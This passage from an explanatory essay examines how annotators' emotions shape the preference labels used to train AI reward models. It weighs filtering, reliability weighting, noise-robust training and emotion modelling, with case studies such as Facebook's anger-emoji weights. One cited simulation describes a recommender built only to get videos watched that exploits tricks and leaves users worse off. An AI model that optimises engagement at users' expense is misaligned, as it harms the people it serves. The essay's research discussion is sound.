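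None of these is a sensible account of a person, but each is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible account also has an opposite that predicts the same labels and is about equally simple. The opposite of "values gentleness and chooses well", for example, is "hates gentleness and chooses as badly as possible".

Armstrong and Mindermann also say that a sensible account of human values is probably much more complex than the silly ones. This conjecture is the weakest part of their argument, because if people's behaviour really does come from values and biases, the shortest full description of it might have to include them. The reversed twin would still be a problem in that case.

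People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people agree because they share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

Testing people is more informative than watching them, but it doesn't always work. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who repeatedly chose between options and learned from the results. A user who misperceived the results in a fixed way made the same pattern of choices as an accurate user in a world where the options had different results, and three methods of distinguishing them did no better than chance. Making a chosen option fail repeatedly exposed users who discounted bad news about options they already favoured, usually within 16 to 27 rounds, but it can't expose some kinds of fixed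 misperception. A flinch that affects every blunt answer equally seems closer to a fixed misperception.

Mistaking a bias for a value can harm users. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that recommends videos. Its users responded both to things they enjoyed, such as a good story, and to tricks, such as cliff-hangers. A system that had information about both and was designed only to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos users would enjoy most left them better off, although they watched only about 46% of those videos to the end. The researchers could calculate the effect on users because they had decided in advance which features were tricks, but a developer with preference labels doesn't have that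 list.

### What would separate a value from a flinch

To infer values from choices, a developer has to add assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasoning well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that a person's values should exclude their unconscious fears and prejudices, if the person wants that. Under this assumption, a developer could treat an annotator's flinch at bluntness as an error if the annotator would rather not flinch. If the annotator thinks people are right to recoil from bluntness, the reaction would count as part of their values.

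*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that people choose less rationally in some comparisons than in others. When its method detects signs of bias, it adjusts how rational it assumes the choice was. This improved what the reward model learned even when the detection was imperfect. But the paper also warns that it is paternalistic to let an AI model decide what is true despite what people have explicitly said.

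Once a developer has made such assumptions, measurements can narrow the possibilities. The developer could show annotators blunt and gentle versions of the same advice to measure how much tone alone affects their choices, though this wouldn't establish whether tone should affect them. Following up with users could show whether gentle answers help them more, which matters if the target is the user's success rather than the annotator's values.

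To estimate d, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies that compare people's ratings with and without induced stress. They note that these studies would need ethical review because they could retraumatise some participants. Even a precise estimate would show only that stress changes the labels. Calling that change an error assumes the unstressed judgment is better. That assumption is reasonable for exhaustion, but less clearly so when distress reminds an annotator what it is like to need comfort.

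Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is stronger, and she decides to stay in. She may want to win money and be judging from her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging from his confidence. An observer who could see that she was calculating from the cards would conclude that she wants the money. To see this in a real person, the observer would first have to know what her brain signals mean. An annotator's racing heart would be easier to measure, but it could accompany either a mere flinch or a firm belief that the user deserves better.

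## Filtering and weighting emotional labels

Developers who can't tell whether a label reflects an annotator's values or a momentary reaction still have to decide which labels to trust. They can drop labels that look unreliable, give some annotators more weight than others, or use a training method that allows for some labels being wrong. The common methods are designed to detect carelessness, disagreement or inconsistency rather than emotion, so their effect on an emotional label depends on which of these it resembles.

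### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as a comparison where one reply is gibberish. Developers drop annotators who fail too many checks. This removes people who click without reading, on the assumption that those who do read will give usable labels.

Attention checks have obvious answers, and feelings mostly matter when the answer isn't obvious. An upset annotator who reads every word will pass. The checks may catch someone too exhausted to read, but not someone whose mild weariness makes them prefer the kinder reply. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators who pass attention checks still contradict themselves.

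### Agreement filters

Developers often discard pairs on which annotators disagree, or give them less weight. OpenAI similarly screened people applying to label data for InstructGPT by how often they agreed with its researchers.

There is a statistical case for this. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't distinguish a pair that splits people 55 to 45 from one that splits them 95 to 5. More labels would reveal the difference, but Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the split for an evenly divided pair to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 97 labels.

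They propose a cheaper filter, in which developers train a first reward model on all the labels, measure the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair, and keep only the pairs with large gaps. GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs 12 times each, and its judgments were more consistent on pairs with larger gaps. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, it matched the original human label on 83%. Chatbots trained with the filtered data also did better when GPT-4 judged them.

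But the first reward model learns from everyone's labels, including any shift caused by emotion. If most annotators are drawn to warmth, pairs of one warm and one blunt reply will have large gaps and pass the filter. Such a filter therefore tends to remove the effects of feelings that only a few annotators have, which would mostly have averaged out anyway, and keep the effects of those most annotators share.

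The filter can also remove the most informative labels. Suppose ten annotators compare two descriptions of a town. Description A is more detailed, but it calls a local minority by a nickname that outsiders don't know is insulting. The two annotators who belong to that minority are hurt and choose B, while the other eight choose A.

If the developer keeps only pairs with at least 90% agreement, this pair is discarded and the reward model learns nothing from it about the nickname. If the developer accepts 80% agreement and records the majority's choice, the reward model learns that A is better. If the developer scores annotators by how often they side with the majority, the two annotators in the minority will lose points and may eventually lose the job, which would also remove their judgments of everything else.

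The eight raters didn't recognise the nickname, so their votes give no evidence about whether it is an insult, but the two objections do. Suppose members of the minority object to 90% of real insults and 5% of harmless words. An objection is then 18 times as likely if the nickname is an insult as if it is harmless, so one objection would raise an initial 20% probability of an insult to 82%. If the goal is to learn whether a description insults people, the filter has deleted the informative reactions.

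A dissenter may also have misread the question, and the vote count doesn't distinguish the two cases. A developer who keeps annotator IDs can check whether the same people repeatedly object to the same sort of thing, a pattern that careless mistakes would rarely produce.

### Consistency filters

Agreement filters compare labels from different annotators, while consistency filters compare labels from the same annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a spectrum of labels that starts with non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. These contain no signal, and developers should drop them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, contain some signal, and the remedy is better questions. Genuine preferences contain the most signal and are suitable for training.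 A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers labels from people who misunderstood the task or didn't read properly.

To find where a label falls on this spectrum, a developer can show an annotator the same item on another day, reword it, or swap the order of the replies. The developer can also check whether the annotator's answers to several questions about one value are consistent. A basic version, repeating 5% of the items, would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

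Few datasets include such repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues found some in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies up to 100. In 136 of the 683 cases where someone scored two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 44 of those 136 involved an identical prompt, reply and model, so in the others the person may have been responding to a real difference.

In the 44 exact repeats, the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

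This classification depends on their interpretation. They called every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. A change of mood might explain it, since an irritable person may score everything lower, but they had no measure of mood.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

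In four more pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, and 8% of ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. Some of these reversals may be reasonable. In one prompt, the user says they want to avoid risks and asks which household items people misuse for self-injury. The other prompt is much the same but lacks the explanation. The researchers expected the explanation to make the first prompt seem safer, but one annotator rated its harmfulness 45 and the other prompt's 0. This annotator may have been careless, or may have been alarmed because the first prompt sounded like it came from someone who was struggling. If they were alarmed for that reason, the test would count a perceptive reaction as an error.

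The researchers then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the person rated.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the shift in mean ratings from filtering, but in the detailed results it is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half moves the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

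Filtering out the inconsistent annotators also flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure is hard to interpret too. In simulations with five annotators voting on each prompt, restricting the vote to the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, compared with 11 for the less consistent half. A random half might also have changed some, but the simulations didn't test one.

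Despite these reservations, the results show that the choice of annotators matters. They don't show that the filtered verdicts are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering improves a reward model.

Their measure may even favour some emotional annotators. Someone who recoils from any mention of self-harm and rates every such prompt at 95 will look very consistent, while someone who gives 95 to a request for instructions and 10 to a worried parent's question will look inconsistent despite making a sensible distinction. This could partly explain why the more consistent annotators gave harsher ratings.

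A stable prejudice also passes consistency tests. An annotator who always marks down replies written in African American English will do so next month, whatever the order or wording. Strain that lasts for months can also pass. Consistency filters are better at removing feelings that come and go. But people in the kidney study changed their answers more often when the facts were evenly balanced, so these filters also penalise honest indecision.

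### Reliability weights

Developers can also keep every annotator but give some of them less influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using consistency tests to give each annotator a reliability score, then multiplying the reward model's penalty for mispredicting that annotator's labels by the score:

total penalty = sum over annotators of (reliability × penalty on that annotator's labels)

Suppose six annotators with a reliability of 0.95 prefer a firm reply, and four with a reliability of 0.60 prefer a comforting one. The firm reply gets 60% of the unweighted vote. Weighting each vote by reliability raises its share to 70% (5.7 out of 8.1). This is an improvement if the four were guessing. But if they were torn because both replies had merit, the weighting makes a close question look more settled than it is.

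The scores are also imprecise. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but even with 20, the measured score of someone who gives the same answer 85% of the time will typically be off by about eight percentage points.

A single weight per annotator may not be enough. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators, and annotators' age, politics, education and psychological traits predicted very little of it. An annotator could be consistent about privacy but inconsistent about grief, and a single weight would treat both kinds of label the same way.

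Dawid and Skene's 1979 method doesn't need repeated items. It estimates observers' error rates when the correct answers are unknown, by finding the answers and error rates that best explain everyone's judgments. The majority usually has a lot of influence on the estimated answers, so the two annotators who recognised the insulting nickname would look error-prone.

### Training that expects wrong labels

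Noise-robust losses keep all the labels but change the penalty used in training to allow for errors. The simplest ones assume that each annotator has a real preference and that something, such as a slip of the finger, then reverses the recorded choice with probability e. If p is the probability that an annotator really prefers the warm reply, the probability that the label favours it is

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

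A flip rate e of 0.10 has the same effect as a fifth of annotators choosing by coin flip, and lowers a preference of 0.73 to about 0.68. A developer who knows e can recover the original 0.73 by subtracting e from the observed preference and dividing the result by 1 − 2e.

Rearranging the formula shows what such errors can't do:

observed preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

As long as e is below 0.5, the two sides have the same sign, so random flips can't put the less popular reply ahead, but a shared emotional push can. Suppose 45% of annotators would prefer the warm reply on its merits, and a push towards comfort adds 15 percentage points. The labels then favour the warm reply by 60% to 40%. Correcting for a flip rate of 10% would give (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 62.5%, which is even further from 45%.

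Two early methods of this kind, cDPO (2023) and rDPO (2024), assume a single flip rate for the whole dataset. Both adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a flip rate for each comparison from the length of the replies, how predictable the text is to the chatbot being trained, and how strongly that chatbot favours one reply over the other.

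When the estimated flip rate is 0.5, the method ignores the label. Above 0.5, it treats the label as evidence for the reply the annotator rejected. Below 0.5, it still uses the label but discounts it, especially if the chatbot gave the annotator's choice a low probability. In ordinary DPO, a label's pull on the chatbot is 1 minus that probability. If the probability is 10%, the pull is 0.90, which the new method reduces to about 0.21 at a flip rate of 0.20. If the probability is 70%, the pull falls much less, from 0.30 to 0.20. A model tends to give a low probability to an objection that few other annotators share, so the method could suppress the two offended annotators' labels without any explicit filter.

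Xu and colleagues tested the method by reversing up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. With 40% reversed in one of them, a small model trained with their method picked the better reply 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the best rival method. With no labels deliberately reversed, the figures were 73% and 71%. The large advantage came from artificial errors, which a formula had generated from features of the text, including length. The method used those features to find the errors. The experiments didn't measure anyone's feelings, so they can't show whether the method would recognise labels swayed by emotion.

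The method also assumes that errors usually come from outside the decision, as when something distracts the annotator. Some incidental affect fits this assumption, but integral affect doesn't. The proof that the method recovers the real preferences also assumes an accurate estimate of the flip rates, so for emotional labels, a developer would already have to know how much of each choice came from a reflexive emotional reaction.

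### Facebook's weight for anger

Facebook weighted emotional reactions directly, although it did so to rank posts, not to train a chatbot. Users could respond to a post with a like or with an emoji for love, laughter, surprise, sadness or anger. From 2017, the ranking formula counted each emoji as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that an emoji takes more effort than a like and suggests a stronger reaction.

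In early 2018 Facebook included these weights in a new measure of "meaningful social interactions". A reaction was still worth five points, and a substantial comment was worth 30 (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). To help choose the numbers, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people about which interactions they found meaningful. But a researcher quoted in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* pointed out that the document describing the surveys doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts.

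Facebook then cut the weight of anger in stages:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love reaction, in likes | Points from 100 angry reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| After a cut in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| After a cut in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 150 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Merrill and Oremus date the cut to zero to September 2020, while an internal post that Metz describes planned it for about 1 October.

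By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Managers still rejected a plan to give different emotions different weights worldwide. Later research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Even then, staff consulted the communications team on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for the reaction would be more "externally defendable".

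Critics of the press coverage replied that love had received the same extra weight. Reason (2021) pointed out that users clicked love about 11 billion times a week and angry only 429 million times. At five points each, love would have contributed 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion, so the formula was hardly designed to promote anger above all. But ranking compares individual posts, so a post with 100 angry reactions would still beat one with 400 likes, other things being equal, regardless of how many love reactions other posts received.

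Facebook's own data scientists reported that after the angry reaction's weight fell to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. These results can't be attributed to that change alone, because at the same time the company raised the weight of love and sad reactions to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to manipulate the system.

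The anger probably did contain information, but Facebook had misread it. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry emoji to signal dislike, but under the formula those clicks led to more posts of that kind being shown. Setting the weight to zero corrected that mistake but also discarded the information. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. The emoji didn't distinguish anger at a corrupt official from anger at an invented story about one.

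Ranking posts by engagement can favour anger even without a special weight for it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. The engagement-based feed showed more tweets expressing anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, yet users got less value from its political tweets. Changing the weight of one emoji wouldn't fix this, because angry users can also reply or repost.

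## Correcting, re-asking and modelling emotional reactions

Filtering and weighting leave an annotator's first answer unchanged and only adjust how much it counts. Developers can also ask the annotator again, estimate what they would have said in better conditions, or record the emotional reaction as separate data. These methods all take more resources than filtering, and someone still has to decide which version of the annotator's judgment to trust.

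### Asking again

The simplest approach is to show an annotator the same pair again on another day. Consistency filters use such repeats to score annotators, but repeats can also help explain why an answer changed. It also helps to repeat some pairs on the same day, as Keswani and colleagues did in the kidney study. Suppose an annotator contradicts themselves on 10% of pairs repeated within an hour and 18% of pairs repeated on different days. Moods have little time to change within an hour, so the 10% probably comes from mistakes and close calls. The extra eight percentage points come from something that differed between the days.

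That could be a mood or a change of mind, and the kidney data couldn't distinguish the two. People who took longer over a comparison were, if anything, slightly less consistent, even after allowing for how evenly matched they seemed to find the patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect reasons as well as choices. But asking for reasons can change an attitude, as Haidt noted.

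Rewording the question can also change people's answers without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short routes.

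People can sensibly compare routes by the points each one collected or by what the researchers call regret, which is how far a route's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can do well on points but badly on regret. A training algorithm has to assume that people compare routes in a particular way, so the researchers tried to make people's choices fit that assumption.

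The first experiment displayed each route's points or regret on the screen, with about 40 people in each group. People's choices moved clearly towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Developers can't do this in practice, because they would need to know the scores they are trying to learn.

They then taught groups of ten people to work out one of the numbers themselves. This had a strong effect in the game people had practised. In a new game, those who had learned to count points still did so, but training in regret made no clear difference. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired out the people trained in it.

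Finally, they changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, one question significantly moved people towards a way of comparing routes it was not meant to encourage.

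The algorithm did not always learn more from choices that fit the assumption better. Training people to count points made their choices more predictable, but the algorithm learned worse scores from those choices.

A developer could apply this to the panicking user by asking "Which reply will help this person more tomorrow?" instead of "Which reply is better?" An annotator who was drawn to the warm reply might then answer differently without being less kind. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew what their participants valued because they had taught the participants the points. With chatbot replies, nobody can check whether the new question revealed a judgment the annotator already held or created a new one.

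### Correcting a feeling or arguing someone out of it

Asking annotators to calculate carefully isn't always better than relying on their intuition. In the new game, people without special training already made choices that fitted regret fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that encouraging quick, intuitive judgments of regret might work better than teaching people to calculate it.

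Suppose an annotator rejects a reply because it makes them uneasy, can't say why when asked, and switches to preferring it. The switch corrects an error if the unease came from prejudice against the writer's dialect, but it discards good evidence if the unease came from years of hearing how such remarks affect people. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT‑4o, even though they couldn't fully explain why.

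It helps to know what changed the annotator's mind. An annotator alarmed by a drug dose has a good reason to switch after learning that the dose is safe, but not after merely failing to defend their alarm. A developer could test whether a discussion informs annotators or just pushes them by randomly giving some the case for one reply and others the case for its rival. If both groups move equally towards whichever case they heard, their new ratings mostly reflect persuasion. Asking again a week later, without the arguments, would show whether the change lasted.

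Even telling people what their values are can alter their judgments. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues had participants answer 14 questions, then gave them randomly assigned assessments of their morality. Participants told by a supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour kidney patients who had longer to live. The assessments had a stronger effect when they seemed to come from expert psychologists. A tool that tells annotators "this label doesn't match your values" could therefore create the values it is meant to detect.

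### Predicting what a calmer person would say

Developers can't ask every annotator to reconsider every label, but they could try to predict how annotators would answer on reconsideration. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have worked on this, with kidney allocation as their main example. Their book *Moral AI* (2024) proposes combining general moral principles with learning from people's judgments of particular cases.

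Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, explain the procedure. They describe a surgeon whom the hospital woke at 3 a.m. to decide which patient should get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had only minutes to decide, couldn't review the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. The aim is to predict what such a surgeon would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial:

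1. Ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should affect the decision, and which should not.
2. Edit the list and check it with new participants.
3. Ask people to choose between patients when the facts on the list conflict, and let them flip a coin if they see no important difference.
4. Train a model to predict each person's choices.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

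To correct for ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their answers changed. The idea comes from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To look for confusion, researchers could describe patients with three, six or nine facts. Someone who gives a fact great weight only when the description has nine may be confused, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the fact might matter more in that context. To reduce bias, researchers would leave out features such as race. Because a postcode can stand in for race, they would then check whether otherwise similar Black and white patients had the same chance of a kidney.

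They also count "excessive emotion" as a distortion, since intense anger, disgust or fear can make people fixate on a few facts or on irrelevant ones. But their proposed experiments cover only ignorance, confusion and bias, so they offer no way to tell when an emotion is excessive. In her talk slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg suggests that people train a model of their own morality when they are calm and have time to think. The model would later tell them what their "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would say. Giubilini and Savulescu's *The artificial moral advisor* proposes a similar system that would be "dispassionate" in applying the user's own principles.

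A rested, comfortable annotator may underestimate how a curt reply will feel to someone panicking at midnight, although calm would probably help a surgeon at 3 a.m.

Correcting for bias also requires deciding what counts as bias, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely largely on surveys for this. The vast majority of their participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, but participants disagreed about whether criminal records and dependent children should. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that correcting for bias doesn't impose outside standards, because people already criticise one another for being biased.

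This is a good defence when an annotator agrees that an influence on their judgment was a mistake. It is weaker when most people think a minority is too easily offended, since a survey would then list the minority's hurt as a bias. Judging each annotator by their own standards would protect the minority, but it would also leave prejudice uncorrected in any annotator who saw nothing wrong with it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that no survey can establish what should really matter.

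They also want the surgeon to keep the final decision. When the model disagrees, the surgeon has a reason to stop and think. Similarly, when an annotator's label differs from the prediction, developers could ask the annotator again instead of replacing the label.

### Recording the feeling separately

A preference label combines a feeling and a judgment, but annotators could report them separately by answering "Which reply is better?" and "How did each reply make you feel?" Asking about feelings first could change which reply they choose because, according to affect-as-information theory, people discount a feeling once they notice where it came from. If annotators choose first, they may report whichever feeling justifies their choice.

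Developers could also ask about mood before an annotator reads anything, and give that answer to the reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A(s) − r_B(s))))

where r_A(s) is the score that annotators in state s would give to reply A. In the earlier example, 50% of ordinary annotators and 65% of strained ones preferred the warm reply. A standard reward model learns a single gap of about 0.12 from the mixture. A model that knows each annotator's state would learn a gap of 0 for ordinary annotators and 0.62 for strained ones. The developer could then train the chatbot on the ordinary scores, which would remove the effect of strain.

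Modelling annotators' emotional state only works if the annotators under strain are otherwise similar to the rest. If a company gives all its upsetting prompts to one team, the model can't separate the team's mood from its members' values, so comparing the same people on different days is better. The developer also has to choose whether to use the scores people give when strained or when calm, and the calm scores aren't always better.

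Correcting for the annotator's reaction to the reply itself would be a mistake. Suppose a reply mocks a grieving user, and annotators reject it because it makes them angry. A model that subtracts the effect of anger would score the reply as if the mockery had angered no one.

Other methods preserve disagreement between annotators. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which predicts how each annotator would label an item and has the developer choose explicitly whose predictions count. A jury for abusive comments, for example, could include more people from the groups that such comments target. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

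Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. If 70 annotators gave a 1 and 30 gave a −3 to the reply that told a sick tenant they should have saved more, its average would be −0.2, the same as for a reply that everyone finds slightly poor. The range shows that the reply badly upsets some people, and a cautious developer could avoid replies whose lowest scores are very low. But a wide range can also come from careless labels or passing moods.

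Variational preference learning (2024) estimates a hidden profile from a few of a person's choices and uses it to adjust the scores for that person. If the person made all those choices on one bad afternoon, the profile may reflect their mood that day rather than their usual preferences. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on one person's choices predicted that person better than a model trained on everyone's, though the pooled model was also of a different type. In three of four tests, the individual models became less accurate over time for the least stable participants. Developers who keep individual profiles should therefore build them from several days of labels and update them.

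### Working backwards from an emotion

A feeling can also be evidence of what a person wants. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modelled how people predict players' emotions on a British game show. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

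The model works in three steps:

1. From a player's choice, it infers how much they care about money, about fairness and about their reputation, and what they expected the other player to do.
2. It compares the result with what the player wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
3. It turns those comparisons into predictions of 20 emotions.

For example, a player whose opponent steals leaves with nothing, whether the player split or stole. Both the model and people predict more envy if the player split and more regret if the player stole.

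The model's predictions matched people's at 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This fell to 0.76 when the researchers stopped the model from inferring motives from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when they removed everything except money. The model was worse at predicting how people would adjust their answers for particular players, such as a software engineer or a city councillor, scoring 0.44.

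The inference can also run backwards. If values and events together produce emotions, then an emotion and an event reveal something about values:

P(values | reaction, event) is proportional to P(reaction | values, event) × P(values)

Psychologists call this reverse appraisal. Houlihan and colleagues cite an earlier model in which observers take a smile at an outcome as a sign that the person wanted it, and wide eyes as a sign that the person didn't expect it.

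Suppose 40% of annotators care a lot about users' dignity, and 70% of them get angry at a reply that mocks a user, compared with 10% of the other annotators. An angry annotator then has an 82% chance of caring a lot about dignity. But if everyone is at the end of a hard shift, and this raises the share of the other annotators who get angry from 10% to 50%, the chance falls to 48%. The developer therefore needs to know about the shift before drawing conclusions from the anger.

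The type of emotion can add detail that a preference label lacks. Disappointment, for example, suggests that the annotator expected more from the reply. However, Houlihan and colleagues compared their model with observers' predictions, not with the players' actual feelings. The model therefore describes how people think emotions work, and people are sometimes wrong about that. Inferring values from emotions also requires assuming how values produce emotions, so it is still subject to the limits on inferring values from behaviour.

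A game show also has few choices and clear payoffs, whereas a chatbot's reply can please or offend in many ways. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) infers people's values from their choices in economic games and estimates how uncertain each inference is. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) moves closer to ordinary life, using language models to work out which considerations matter in short stories about sharing food. Both start from what people did, so a further step would be to add reports of what people felt.

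### AI raters

Replacing annotators with AI models does not necessarily remove the influence of emotion. Language models learn from text by people who had feelings about what they were describing, and emotional wording can affect the models' judgments too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, by contrast, expected that a properly programmed AI would not be misled by intense emotions.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum. For example, someone who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter might do so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7.

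| Model | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Positive emotions usually made an action seem more acceptable and negative ones less so, though only four of the seven models showed both effects. The most capable models' judgments changed least. Remorse, though a negative emotion, made an action seem more acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the person knows they did something wrong.

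Some of these changes could be reasonable, since remorse is evidence about a person. The results of a second test are harder to excuse. Saim and Jiang used sets of nearly identical claims, such as expecting dinner from a boyfriend because it is an anniversary or because the speaker cheated on him. They added the same emotion to every claim in a set, so the reasonable claims should have stayed on top. Models instead ranked the unreasonable claims higher in 3% to 20% of sets, depending on the model and the emotion.

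Four human annotators also rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern typical of the models, and negative emotions changed the annotators' individual averages by between −0.26 and +0.85. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic shifts, but four people are too few to establish that. The added emotions were those of the person in the story, so the study doesn't show how raters' own moods affect their ratings.

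AI raters don't get tired, and their errors are easier to find because developers can test them on thousands of altered examples. But if a company uses one model to produce all its labels, and that model favors warm wording, every label will share the bias. Four human annotators who react differently to remorse will at least disagree, so the developer can see that there is something to investigate.

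### Testing one disputed pair

Suppose a user says her boyfriend wants her phone password and constant access to her location because he worries about her. She asks how to set up location sharing. Reply A gives clear instructions. Reply B gives the same instructions, explains how to turn sharing off, and asks whether she is comfortable with the arrangement. Most annotators choose A, but some choose B and say A alarmed them. The developer wants to know which reply better protects the user.

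The alarm could come from a passing state, if the annotator has spent the morning reading about abuse. It could come from a lasting disposition, such as a dislike of all location sharing. Or it could be information, if the boyfriend's demand is a warning sign that A ignores. Four tests can help to separate these explanations:

1. Randomly vary whether annotators see the pair after neutral work or after distressing material that they would have had to read anyway. Ask for their choice first and their feelings afterwards.
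2. Show the alarmed annotators the same pair a week later, after neutral work and with the replies in the opposite order.
3. Show them a version in which the user wants her sister to be able to find her when she goes running at night.
4. Ask specialists in domestic abuse, who have not seen the labels, whether A misses a risk.

| Test | Passing state | Lasting disposition | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
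| After distressing work | Much more alarm than after neutral work | About the same alarm | About the same alarm |
| A week later | Alarm mostly gone | Alarm remains | Alarm remains |
| Sister version | Little alarm once the state has passed | Alarm remains | Alarm mostly gone |
| Specialists | See no risk | See no risk | See a risk |

This is too expensive for every pair, but a developer could use it on a few pairs of a kind that often divides annotators.

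A real result would probably be mixed. Suppose 25 of 100 annotators choose B and report alarm after neutral work, compared with 45 of 100 after distressing work. The difference of 20 percentage points is about three times the typical random error, so the distressing work probably had an effect. Of the 25, 20 are still alarmed a week later, and five of those are also alarmed by the sister version. That leaves 15 who were responding to the boyfriend's demand. If the specialists confirm that the demand is a warning sign, those 15 noticed a danger that most of their group missed, and the developer shouldn't let the majority outvote them.

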